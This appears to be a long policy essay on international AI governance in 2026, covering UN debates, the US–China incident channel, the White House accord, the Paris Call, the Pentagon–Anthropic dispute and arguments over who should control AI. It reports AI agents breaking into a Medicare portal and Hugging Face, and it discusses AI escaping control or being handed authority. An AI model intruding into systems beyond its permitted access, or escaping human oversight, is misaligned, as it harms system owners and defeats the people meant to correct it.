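Thérèse Kayikwamba Wagner, the foreign minister of the Democratic Republic of the Congo, told the Council that developing countries should not merely receive standards they had little part in shaping. Prime Minister John Briceño of Belize feared dependence on "technologies and rules designed elsewhere". These complaints apply equally to Washington's approach and to an American-led standards body like the one Demis Hassabis proposed. Liberia's ambassador, Lewis Brown, was more worried about delay and warned that hesitation now could lead to catastrophe.

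Developing countries also have much to gain from AI. A World Bank report cited by The Straits Times found that they could fit a century's development into a decade if they quickly closed gaps in power, connectivity and skills. This helps explain why so many of them ask for computing power and training in the same speech as safety rules. They are also poorly equipped to handle an accident. Rich countries have about 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six, according to the UN's technology envoy, Amandeep Singh Gill, in HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados*.

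The most concrete demands came from Prime Minister Mia Mottley of Barbados in November. Berliner Zeitung's *„Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit“* reports that she said yes when asked whether an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a bank in Barbados, and whether her government needed an emergency off switch. She said she would make the switch a condition of purchase.

A buyer can ask for such a switch without waiting for a treaty, though Barbados alone is too small a customer to insist on one. The switch would not have helped the bank in the example, because it would turn off the AI that Barbados had bought, while the agent attacking the bank might be running in a data centre in another country. Liability would be more useful in that case, provided that a court in Barbados could make a foreign company pay.

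Asian governments took different positions. Bangladesh's foreign minister, Khalilur Rahman, who presided over the General Assembly debate, said that many delegations had asked who designs AI, who benefits and who answers for harm. India signed a declaration with the United States in February that favoured entrepreneurship and innovation. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, supported exchanges on risk assessment but said that states could differ in how they supervise models, according to Libnanews' *International security of the AI* (2026).

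### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

Trump received Xi Jinping at the White House on 24 September, the day after the Council meeting. Xi said that both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to Hürriyet Daily News (2026). Axios' *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reported that the United States then announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for AI incidents, which US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent had worked on with the Chinese vice premier, He Lifeng. The channel is meant to let each country notify the other of AI-related threats, according to Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says*.

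This is a small agreement between the two governments that matter most. The press accounts describe no signed text, no list of incidents that either side must report, no deadline and no penalty for failing to report. A 1971 agreement between the United States and the Soviet Union is a fairly encouraging precedent. They agreed to tell each other at once about any accident that might detonate a nuclear weapon, because neither wanted an accident to be mistaken for an attack. An AI agent that escaped from an American company and broke into a Chinese power station could cause the same kind of misunderstanding.

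A communication channel between governments works only if the other side answers. After an American jet shot down a Chinese balloon in February 2023, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Washington also cannot report an incident it does not know about. According to Görgen's *The AI “owners” are in and out of control* (2026), OpenAI learned in August that one of its agents had broken into Australia's Medicare portal, but did not notify the Australian government until 10 September, when it used a public mailbox. If a developer took as long to tell its own government about an intrusion in China, the Chinese might well discover it first and interpret it without an explanation from Washington.

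### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using his new name for AI. Amodei signed for Anthropic and Greg Brockman for OpenAI. The other four were Elon Musk of xAI, Google's Sundar Pichai, Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, and Jensen Huang, who then ran the chipmaker Nvidia. The accord has four layers, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* sets out:

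- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including cyber, biological and chemical risks, and makes sure that they do not hack other systems.
- An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the company's board receives the reports and oversees the repairs.

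The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and accepted that it might eventually make sense to turn the measures into law. Trump called the accord "morally binding". The House speaker, Mike Johnson, spoke of consequences for companies that broke it but did not say what they would be. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) points out that the text has no enforcement mechanism and leaves open who chooses the auditors and what standards they apply. Auditors may not be thorough if the company they audit chooses, pays and instructs them.

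Kimberlee Weatherall, a law professor at the University of Sydney, objected that the accord lets companies define safety for themselves. Görgen adds that no public authority receives the auditors' reports. The accord, as reported, has outside auditors assess the companies, and no company has to show its results to a competitor. Yet Musk defended it as companies "grading each other's homework", which he thought better than grading only their own, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *Tech leaders sign AI self-regulation pledge* (2026).

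The accord is still better than some of its critics admit. It covers training as well as release, which the Hugging Face attack showed was necessary. Companies also sometimes restrain themselves. The day before the signing, OpenAI withheld its Astra 6.1 model because it had failed internal safety tests. That is some evidence that self-regulation can work, although a company that had approved the same model would have faced no penalty under the accord.

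The three largest developers may soon write more of the rules themselves. Görgen reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have been meeting since July to create a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. Its tasks would include defining how companies report incidents. Governments would then be adopting or disputing a definition that the companies were already using.

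### The Paris Call

On 9 November President Emmanuel Macron of France gathered about 50 leaders, executives and researchers, many of them by video. The meeting ended with the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The first signatories were the leaders of Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway, and ten companies, according to Haber's *Yapay zeka güvenliği için ülkeler ve teknoloji devleri güçlerini birleştirdi* (2026). The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Hugging Face and Microsoft. Four civil society groups also signed, including Yoshua Bengio's LawZero. The organisations of all four people who had briefed the Council in September therefore supported the text.

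ABC Color's *Macron reúne a gobiernos y empresas tecnológicas para impulsar la seguridad* (2026) reports that the signatories committed to building a common framework for evaluating advanced models, covering misuse and loss of control. They will draw on an existing international network of government testing institutes and publish non-sensitive results in a standard format in one public repository. They also agreed to strengthen early warnings of serious incidents and to study whether to create a dedicated international mechanism.

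Developers promised to disclose known risks, help qualified independent experts evaluate their models, and design the models so they can be interrupted. Governments promised confidential channels for whistleblowers and clearer rules on who is liable for large-scale damage, including damage across borders. The liability commitment would answer part of Mottley's question about the bank, if the governments carry it out.

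The Paris Call comes closer than anything else to what the executives requested. The public repository could be very useful, because if several institutes tested the same model and published results in the same format, outsiders could spot a suspiciously good score. However, The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) notes that the text promises outside testing only "where appropriate". The French communiqué included no timetable or sanctions.

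The list of first signatories also had serious gaps. Bessent, representing the United States, and the leaders of Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone took part but did not sign. China, Google, Meta and xAI did not sign either. Britain's absence from the list is odd, given its plans for the G20 and its AI Security Institute, whose expertise Burnham offered at the meeting.

On 23 November Macron said the list of signatories had grown to 18 heads of state and government and 11 AI leaders, according to dpa-AFX's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global AI Safety Framework*. He suggested that companies should have to accept the Paris principles to gain market access. That would add a real penalty to the Call, but France cannot impose it alone because the European Union makes the rules for its single market. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan reported that no official EU representative took part in the 9 November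 meeting.

### Two accounts of Shenzhen

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November in Shenzhen, China. Bessent announced the next day that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions made with AI. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that the AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions".

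The Chinese account was more general. According to Xinhua, cited in Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026), Xi told Trump that the two countries should work together to prevent security risks from AI and keep it under human control. These remarks could cover weapons but do not mention them, and they are more a proposal than an agreement. Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026) found no mention of the military agreement in any written statement released after the talks.

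The missing text matters because Bessent described two different rules, one covering "any military decisions" and the other only "major" actions. The first would forbid a warship's defences from firing automatically at an incoming missile, even if no sailor could react in time, while the second would probably allow it. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how the agreement would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. By contrast, when Joe Biden and Xi agreed in November 2024 that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons, both governments included it in their published accounts.

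Trump described a wider understanding. He told reporters that he and Xi had agreed on some "joint guardrails", and told Fox News that both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes", according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. He would not accept rules that destroyed "trillions of dollars of value". Arab48, an Arabic news site, reports that during the same trip he said the United States opposed any global regulation of AI. These statements are consistent if he meant light rules that the two countries would agree between themselves and each apply at home. Even so, by November he was talking about working with China to regulate risks that he had been calling a hoax in September.

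The United States and China continued to compete despite the talks. Three days before the meeting, the US Commerce Department tightened limits on China's access to advanced chips, including chips that Chinese companies rent in data centres abroad. Bessent said afterwards that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models was for American companies to stay ahead.

### Guterres's deadline

On 23 November, at a summit in Bridgetown, Barbados, António Guterres called on member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks "within the next year". He wanted it to include every region and to have "independent and credible oversight", according to Arab News' *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*. Speaking to reporters at the close of the summit, he more cautiously described this as a call for states to begin discussions.

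According to UA.News' *Guterres calls for global AI safety rules*, the framework would contain common safety measures, coordinated testing, basic transparency requirements and independent evaluation of frontier models. WAM's *UN chief urges global AI safety framework as risks outpace safeguards* (2026) reports that Guterres wanted comparable assessments and shared terms so that different national systems could work together. He did not want every country to adopt the same system. Gill had explained beforehand that the framework would be neither a treaty nor a regulation. This makes it easier for the United States to join, but it is hard to see what the independent overseers could do about a developer that ignored them.

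Macron and Mottley supported stronger rules at the summit. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, conceded that AI was sometimes moving "faster than the speed of safety", though he also wanted it to spread more quickly in poorer countries. Berliner Zeitung found no evidence of commitments from the United States or China, whose responses matter most, although the UN had expected a senior American diplomat and Chinese experts to attend. The closing declaration did not name donors for the initial $3 billion that Guterres hopes to raise for a fund to help countries build their own AI capacity.

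A year is a very short time for the UN. Talks in Geneva on autonomous weapons, which Guterres wants to ban, have gone on for more than a decade, and shortly before the summit governments extended them to 2028. Guterres leaves office at the end of December. Mediafax's *„Omenirea trebuie să păstreze controlul asupra propriei lumi”* reports that he will advise his successor to pay special attention to the control of AI. The successor will have two early chances to make progress, at the Global Dialogue's second session in May 2027 and during Britain's G20 presidency. The governments that signed the Finnish and Norwegian call already form a willing group, but the two most important governments have not signed.

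### How far this falls short of the September requests

The table compares the requests made to the Security Council with the closest thing that governments or companies had agreed by early December.

| Request in September | Closest agreement | What is still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on using AI to make biological weapons (Amodei) | Companies monitor biological risks under the White House accord; Paris signatories will test for them | Any new promise by the United States or China |
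| Common standards for testing models (Altman, Amodei) | A common framework that the Paris signatories have still to build | The tests, the pass marks, and several leading developers |
| Verification that other states keep their commitments (Amodei) | None | Inspectors, methods and consent |
| Shared incident reporting with a common definition (Bengio, and in part the others) | The US–China channel and the Paris early warnings | The definition, a deadline and a duty to report |
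| Sharing of full agent traces (Delangue) | None | A law requiring it |
| Licensing of frontier AI (Bengio) | None | Any government willing to propose it internationally |

Governments have made the most progress on incident reporting, probably because it requires little of them and helps them even when they distrust each other. The US–China channel needs only a definition and a deadline to become a serious agreement. They have made almost no progress on verification. A state can announce a guardrail quickly, but letting a rival check it means opening data centres and company records, which neither the US nor China has offered to do.

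The agreements also lack the signatories needed to bring all frontier models under common tests. Google, Meta and xAI signed the White House accord, which creates no duty to any other country. The governments that signed the Paris Call want international tests, but most frontier developers are outside their jurisdiction. OpenAI and Anthropic signed both texts and could start publishing results in the Paris format immediately. No Chinese developer was among the first signatories of either text, so Chinese models would remain outside the common tests even if every company that signed kept its word.

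## The case for keeping governments in charge

Governments agreed on little in 2026, but the heads of the AI companies repeatedly urged them to take charge. In June, Altman told the G7 leaders at Evian, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine," according to The Star's *OpenAI chief tells G7 to 'not cede responsibilities' to AI giants* (2026). Such appeals rest on the old democratic idea of accountability, which holds that people with power should have to explain their decisions to others who can judge and sanction them.

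### The argument step by step

1. Advanced AI puts everyone at risk, including people who never use it.
2. People whom a decision puts at risk deserve a say in it, through someone they can remove.
3. The public cannot remove the leaders of an AI company.
4. The public can remove a government.
5. Governments should therefore make the main decisions about advanced AI.

The conclusion is slightly too strong. A minister can appoint a regulator and later dismiss it, so voters have some control over the regulator too. The premises support leaving the final decision to people the public can remove, but governments can still delegate technical work to experts who know more. The premises also do not establish which government should decide.

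### How Altman and Amodei use it

Altman told the G7 leaders that citizens of the free world make the rules, and that technologists have no "special wisdom about humanity". Knowing how to build a model does not qualify anyone to decide how much risk other people should bear. At the Security Council in September, he warned that anyone who claimed to be the only trustworthy steward of AI could use that belief "to justify almost anything else", according to Legit.ng's *AI CEOs warn UN council of dangers posed by unchecked artificial intelligence* (2026).

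In September, Jo Ling Kent of CBS asked Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei whether he would give AI technology to the government. He answered "to the right combination of governments", according to Obsolete, a newsletter critical of the industry. He was unsure about handing over the company, but suggested that democratically elected governments might share oversight of it, which he said would take years to arrange. He also told CNN that the technology "belongs to all of us" and that he was uneasy about a few private companies controlling it, according to IBTimes Australia's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei Tells CNN's Anderson Cooper He Fears AI*.

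Altman and Amodei differ over which governments should decide. Axios' *New global order* (2026) reports that Altman told the G7 that OpenAI is an American company and will follow American law, though it respects the sovereignty of other democracies. Amodei wants several governments involved because he thinks one government could abuse AI as easily as one company could.

They also differ over how much power governments need. Amodei's plan, unlike OpenAI's, would let a regulator block a release. Altman worries that frightened people will "trade off a lot of liberty for safety". In *Sam Altman voices fears that control of AI could be centered*, Wheatley (2026) took this as a reference to Amodei. In October Altman said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits and people's agency. He had told the Council that no level of catastrophic risk was acceptable,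 so he presumably meant lesser harms. But by his own argument, voters should decide how much harm to accept. Austin (2026) objects in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now* that "nobody elected Altman to make that choice".

### Who is at risk and who deserves a say

Estimates of the danger vary widely. IBTimes Australia reports that Evan Hubinger, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, has put the chance of AI causing human extinction within ten years above 10%. Amodei would not give a figure, because he thinks the danger depends on choices companies and governments haven't yet made. The computer scientist Yann LeCun is more sceptical. According to EconoTimes' *AI Leaders Debate Whether Humans Can Keep Control of Society's Future* (2026), he points to weaknesses in self-driving and robotics, and to routine tasks that children can do but AI systems still fail.

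The argument requires only that developers impose some risk on outsiders, so it does not depend on Hubinger's figure. OpenAI's agents imposed such a risk when they broke into Hugging Face and an Australian government website, whose users had never agreed to take part in an AI test. LeCun's examples, such as driving, do not count against the argument, because an AI system can break into a server without being able to drive.

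Under what political theorists call the all-affected principle, everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. The philosopher Robert Goodin pointed out in 2007 that, taken literally, this would give almost everyone in the world a vote on almost everything. A narrower rule would give a say only to people who have to obey the decision, but it would exclude a Kenyan whom an American company's model might kill. The wider principle seems right for a risk of that size, although no existing government answers to everyone it would include.

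### Whom the public can remove

The claim that the public cannot remove AI executives is fairly well supported. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, once said that the world should not trust him, or any one person, and added that "the board can fire me", according to Fast Company Middle East. The board did fire him in November 2023, but he returned within five days after investors and most of the staff demanded it, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board. The public had no part in either decision. Customers can leave a company and victims can sue it, but lawsuits depend on courts and laws that governments provide.

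The matching claim, that citizens can vote out their governments, is much weaker. The V-Dem Institute in Sweden, which classifies political systems, estimated in 2025 that 72% of the world's people lived in autocracies, and it counts India as one. Chinese companies build many of the leading AI models, but Chinese citizens cannot vote out the Communist Party, so the argument gives them no reason to prefer control by officials to control by executives. A UN body that gave every state an equal vote would also give many unelected governments a say.

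Even in a democracy, voters may get the chance to remove a government too late. Americans next choose a president in November 2028, and the constitution bars Trump from a third term, so they can vote against his party but not him. The country of geniuses in data centres that Amodei forecasts could arrive before then. Elections let voters punish a mistake and choose someone who will reverse it, but that is of little use if the mistake is irreversible. Legislatures and courts can act between elections, so they may matter more here than the vote.

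Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* likens political institutions to Treebeard, a character in *The Lord of the Rings* so slow that he takes a whole day to say hello. Obsolete reports that in February Amodei suggested representative governments might contribute to Claude's constitution, the document that sets out how the model should behave. He said he would not do it yet because legislation takes too long. That delay is a good reason to give a regulator standing powers in advance, but a poor reason for companies to decide alone in the meantime, because they may make the most important decisions before any government is ready.

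Foreigners have no vote in the United States, whose government matters most for AI because OpenAI, Anthropic and most of their main rivals are based there. About 4% of the world's people live in the country. The June order that cut off foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models also covered non-Americans living in the United States, and it forced Anthropic to suspend the models for every customer, according to *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (Chan, 2026). Carney responded that Canada needed to "build out and diversify". Using other suppliers would protect Canadians from another such order, but Canadians would still have no say in whether the United States issued one.

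Joint governance of the kind Amodei suggested would widen the electorate, but most people would still be outside it. The G7 countries contain about a tenth of humanity, and adding India would raise the share to a little over a quarter. A German voter, for example, could vote out only one of the governments responsible, and each government could blame the others for an unpopular decision.

### What officials can find out

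Voters can judge officials only on what they can see, and officials can see little of what happens inside an AI company. Even officials in the United States, which has more expertise than most countries, have trouble. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, reports that the US government, in its court case with Anthropic, dropped a claim that Anthropic could manipulate ClaudeGov, the company's model for government work, after deployment. If the Pentagon can misjudge a supplier's control over software it has used for sensitive work, a small country's ministry is likely to do worse.

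Unlike most outsiders, governments can legally compel a company to produce records. Austin describes an industry-wide investigation by the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US agency for competition and consumer protection, into harms to consumers. The FTC made the investigation public on 30 September, weeks after opening it.

But the FTC's independence is doubtful. Trump had already threatened to use the government's criminal and regulatory power against AI companies that tried to slow development. Days after the agency's announcement, he appointed its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, to a task force that manages relations with the companies Ferguson was investigating. An official who finds a danger under those conditions may have little incentive to publicise it. Independent experts could tell voters some of what they need to know, if the companies give them access.

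### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A dispute in 2026 partly tested Amodei's fear that one government could abuse AI. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or in weapons that fire without any human involvement. According to Amodei, the Pentagon gave the company three days to accept its terms. At the end of February, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth declared Anthropic a supply chain risk, a label normally reserved for firms tied to foreign adversaries. Formal designations under two laws followed in March. Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government, and Hegseth ordered military contractors to stop doing any business with the company.

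Amodei defended the two limits in a CBS News interview hours after Hegseth's announcement (*Read the full transcript of our interview with Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei*). He said Anthropic accepted 98% or 99% of the uses the Pentagon wanted. On surveillance, he argued that the law had not kept up with technology. The government can legally buy data collected by private firms, and AI now makes it practical to analyse that data in bulk. He accepted that democracies might one day need fully autonomous weapons, but he thought current models were too unpredictable for them and that nobody had settled who would oversee a drone army that needed no soldiers.

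Kent asked why a private company should have more say over military AI than the Pentagon. Amodei began by saying that, as far as Anthropic knew, nobody in the military had yet run into either limit. That does not really answer who should decide when someone does.

The Pentagon holds that a supplier cannot choose which lawful military operations its product supports. Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, told CNBC on 20 November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development, and that weapons developers make up the military's supply chain (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). Michael described much broader restrictions than Amodei, who had said in February that the military already used Claude for combat support. The Pentagon also used Anthropic's models in the Iran war after the talks collapsed, which makes it harder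 to believe that it thought them too unreliable for military work.

Two courts reached opposite results on the Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one designation and found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public views on AI safety. She also blocked Trump's government-wide ban and Hegseth's order to contractors, according to The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic*.

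On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. Republican presidents nominated all three judges. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the Pentagon could reasonably fear that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing national-security work. The majority did not doubt Anthropic's good intentions, but said the law depended "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", as ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, arguing that a contractor that enforces its restrictions openly is not the kind of risk the law covers, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*.

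The appeals ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude from its systems and bar contractors from using it in defence work, but it does not cover the rest of the government. Anthropic asked the full court on 13 October to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026).

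The accountability argument seems at first to favour the Pentagon, because Americans elected the president who chose Hegseth, while nobody elected Amodei. A government can refuse to buy a product whose terms it dislikes, and Amodei offered to keep supplying Claude while the Pentagon moved to a competitor, but the order to contractors went well beyond refusing to buy.

The two uses that Anthropic refused, mass surveillance and autonomous weapons, could make a government harder to remove. The government could use surveillance to watch its opponents, and with autonomous weapons it would no longer depend on soldiers who might disobey. Amodei had already written in January that his main concern about such weapons was too few "fingers on the button", according to The Decoder. The argument that governments should control AI because the public can remove them cannot justify giving them the means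 to stay in office against the public's will.

Still, a company can't be relied on to keep that limit, since its leaders could drop it at any time. Congress could write the limit into law, and the courts could enforce it. Until Congress acts, contract terms like Anthropic's are among the few restraints, and they are expensive to defend. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, and a smaller company might well have given in.

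### Whether the builders have already decided

Some critics think that executives who appeal to democracy while building ever more powerful models have already made the main decision themselves. Obsolete argues that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build AI that can replace human labour, whereas companies ask the public only how to adjust it. Anthropic once asked about 1,000 Americans for their views on Claude's constitution, but it kept the power to decide what to do with their answers. Obsolete offers the analogy of an entrepreneur who had built the first nuclear weapons and was merely open to governments having a say in their use.

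The criticism is stronger because Amodei, who said joint governance would take years, has also written that powerful AI could arrive as soon as next year. Obsolete notes that even Jack Clark, his co-founder, has called AI that needs such heavy investment "anti-democratic". At Evian the executives sat among the heads of state, and Altman met many of them one-to-one, which is access few voters will ever have. Brookings thought Altman sounded like someone prepared to govern if the nations did not.

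The leaders reply that the technology would advance without them. At Evian, Altman, Amodei and Hassabis all urged democracies to work together to stay ahead in AI. They think a democracy that stopped alone would leave AI development to autocracies. Amodei also says that AI will save many lives, and that society, governments, companies and consumers should share decisions about its use rather than leave them to a single decision-maker. He has also asked for a regulator that could block his own models.

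This is a reasonable answer to anyone who wants one company to stop, but it does not explain why nobody asked the public first. Democracies rarely vote on inventions in advance, and none held a referendum on the internet. However, AI differs from the internet in that its own developers have warned it might kill everyone.

A legislature can still restrict or ban what companies have already built, so the critics overstate their case in one respect. But restrictions and bans become harder to impose as customers, investors and armies come to depend on the models. Military officers told Amodei that losing Claude would set them back six to twelve months, or longer.

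### What Americans told pollsters

Americans would probably approve AI regulation if they could vote on it directly. Austin cites a 2026 Wall Street Journal poll in which 57% of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation, and 63% favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction to put safeguards in place. In a Quinnipiac University poll, 86% supported independent safety standards "even if it slows down AI development".

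Support of 86% is remarkable for a question that mentions a drawback. But the drawback is mild, and many respondents might have answered differently if the question had mentioned Trump's main worry, that China could catch up. Experts could also write "independent" standards, so the result does not show that people want politicians to write them. The 63% is hard to interpret because it combines two policies, and some people may object only to a data centre near their homes.

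The polls, which surveyed only Americans, also show that voters have only loose control over any one policy. A majority wanted regulation, but the president they had elected threatened companies that slowed down. Austin sees a handful of officials substituting their own preferences for the public's. A less sinister explanation is that people vote on many issues at once, so a president who wins on prices or immigration has no clear instructions about AI. Either way, being able to remove a government does not ensure that it will do what most people want on AI.

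### Whether AI systems should hold the decisions

In November, industry leaders argued about whether AI systems themselves should ever take over such decisions. Sam Altman had told Axios that "people should run the future, not AI" (*Sam Altman's sobering siren*, 2026). On 18 November he repeated that people should not willingly hand over decisions about humanity's direction, even to far more capable systems. Four days later Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, warned that recursive self-improvement might outpace people's ability to steer AI.

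According to Yeni Şafak's *Tech leaders push back on Anthropic view of handing power to AI*, Axios cited unnamed sources on 25 November in reporting that some Anthropic employees agree that humans will and should safely hand authority to superintelligent AI. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, told Axios that expecting a handover was "extraordinarily common" among people who work on AI safety, though not all of them welcome it. Litigation had also revealed an old Anthropic slide by Jared Kaplan that described a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box".

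Amodei denied the same day that he favours any such handover, and called turning governance over to AI "a terrible idea". NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'* prints his post in full. He wrote that people have claimed since ancient Greece that autocracy makes better or faster decisions than democracy. He doubts it, but even if it were true, he would not give up legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency or security. He rejects government by AI for the same reason. His position fits well with the argument from accountability, since voters could not remove an AI ruler, and a sufficiently capable one might be impossible to remove by any means.

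The evidence that Anthropic wants AI to rule is weak. One phrase on a slide several years old is little indication of the company's plans, and anonymous accounts of what some employees believe do not show what its leaders would do. Rivals also benefit commercially if the public associates the idea with Anthropic. Amodei accused some of them of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products. He has a point, because all the leading companies are automating more and more work.

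Amodei distinguished government by AI from automating particular tasks, such as designing a cancer drug. He supports much of that automation, but Anthropic does not expect it to be safe for Claude to build one frontier model after another without meaningful human supervision or understanding.

Whether a government is still in charge is clear in extreme cases but less clear in its ordinary work. Suppose a ministry uses one AI system to test a frontier model, draft the rule that applies to it and answer the developer's objections, and the minister then signs the rule. Voters can still remove the minister, but if nobody in the ministry can follow the system's reasoning, neither the minister nor a successor has a basis for refusing its advice. To stay in charge, the government would need officials, or advisers they trust, who understand that reasoning well enough to reject the advice when it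 is wrong.

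## The case for giving authority to experts

Governments already rely on specialists in medicine, aviation and banking to make judgements that ministers could rarely make themselves. The power they hand over varies widely. An expert body may give advice, set standards, certify that products meet them, or ban products. Arguments about expert control of AI often go wrong because supporters are defending a body that gives advice, while opponents are objecting to one that can impose a ban.

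### Four powers

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses published research for 195 member governments but cannot make them act on its findings. Its advice can still strongly influence policy. Negotiators drew heavily on its first report, from 1990, when they wrote the UN climate treaty of 1992.

In aviation, nineteen specialists on ICAO's Air Navigation Commission examine proposed safety rules before the agency's council of states adopts them. Finlay (2026), in *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, credits ICAO with replacing a patchwork of national rules and helping to reduce accident rates. Better engines and radar surely helped too, so it is hard to say how much the standards contributed.

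Drug approval is the best-known kind of certification. In the EU, a committee of scientists at the European Medicines Agency judges whether a new drug's benefits outweigh its risks. The European Commission then makes the legal decision on whether companies may sell it, and almost always follows the committee's advice. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration both judges the drug and decides whether it may be sold. Kahn (2026), in *A FINRA for AI?*, notes that many other countries' regulators rely heavily on the American agency's decisions, so those decisions also affect patients whose governments do not control the agency.

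Some central banks can forbid a commercial bank to operate. The European Central Bank can withdraw a bank's licence, as it did to Malta's Pilatus Bank in 2018, and EU treaties bar it from taking instructions from any government. A power to forbid needs a stronger justification than a power to advise, because a minister can ignore bad advice with few consequences, while a wrongly closed bank stays closed unless a court or the central bank reverses the decision.

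### Why governments might delegate

Supporters of giving authority to experts argue that AI changes faster than legislatures can act, that few people have the skills to test it, and that politicians who face elections neglect dangers that are unlikely or slow to develop.

The EU's experience supports the point about speed. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT appeared, and the proposal had no rules specifically for general-purpose models. Legislators had to add them during the negotiations, and the act entered into force only in August 2024. The US Congress had passed no meaningful federal law on AI by July 2026, according to the Los Angeles Times' *DeepMind chief urges Washington to back global AI watchdog* (2026). Hassabis would begin by revising the tests every three months, and no legislature could vote on new ones that often. But a legislature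 could put the aims into law and let a regulator update the tests. The speed of AI is a good reason to delegate tests and thresholds, but a much weaker reason to delegate the choice of which risks are acceptable.

Expertise in testing AI is scarce. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) cites an estimate that only a few dozen organisations in the world evaluate AI. The US government has struggled to keep a director at its own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Kahn reports that the Trump administration replaced its first choice, Colin Burns, because he had worked for Anthropic, and that Chris Fall then resigned after about three months. A government that rules out people who have worked at frontier companies loses many of those who know how to test frontier models. An independent body could protect its staff from such decisions, but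 it would have to hire from the same few people.

Elections may give politicians little reason to prepare for unlikely disasters. If a disaster had a 1% chance of happening each year, a minister who ignored it would have a 96% chance of finishing a four-year term before it happened, although the chance of disaster over 50 years would be about 40%. Voters may make this worse. The political scientists Andrew Healy and Neil Malhotra found in 2009 that American voters rewarded the president's party for spending on disaster relief but not for spending on preparedness. They estimated that a dollar of preparedness prevented about $15 of later damage.

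Governments made central banks independent for a similar reason. Politicians can win votes by lowering interest rates before an election, even if inflation rises afterwards. In 1993 the economists Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that rich countries with more independent central banks had had lower inflation, without clearly slower growth. But while anyone can check a central bank's work against inflation figures, no similar figure would show whether an AI regulator had prevented a catastrophe or just been lucky.

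Experts protected from politicians might also be closer to public opinion on AI than the politicians are. Most Americans told pollsters they wanted AI regulated, but their president did not want regulation, so voters may not be the problem.

### Who has asked for which power

More than 100 researchers and heads of organisations signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September. Geoffrey Hinton, Stuart Russell and Yejin Choi were among them, and the number of signatories had passed 200 by October. News reports described the letter as a call for independent oversight, which is accurate but sounds stronger than the text. The signatories addressed AI companies, not governments, and asked them to let outside evaluators work inside the company under at least five conditions:

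- The evaluators control what they write. No AI company owns them, does other significant business with them or makes payment depend on their findings.
- Each company brings in several organisations with different expertise, and lets them say where they disagree.
- Evaluators publish their methods and findings and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only to protect such things as trade secrets, privacy and security, and only within a time limit.
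- The company cannot retaliate against unflattering conclusions, and the evaluators' funding survives them.
- Evaluators get the same access as highly privileged employees, except to sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders.

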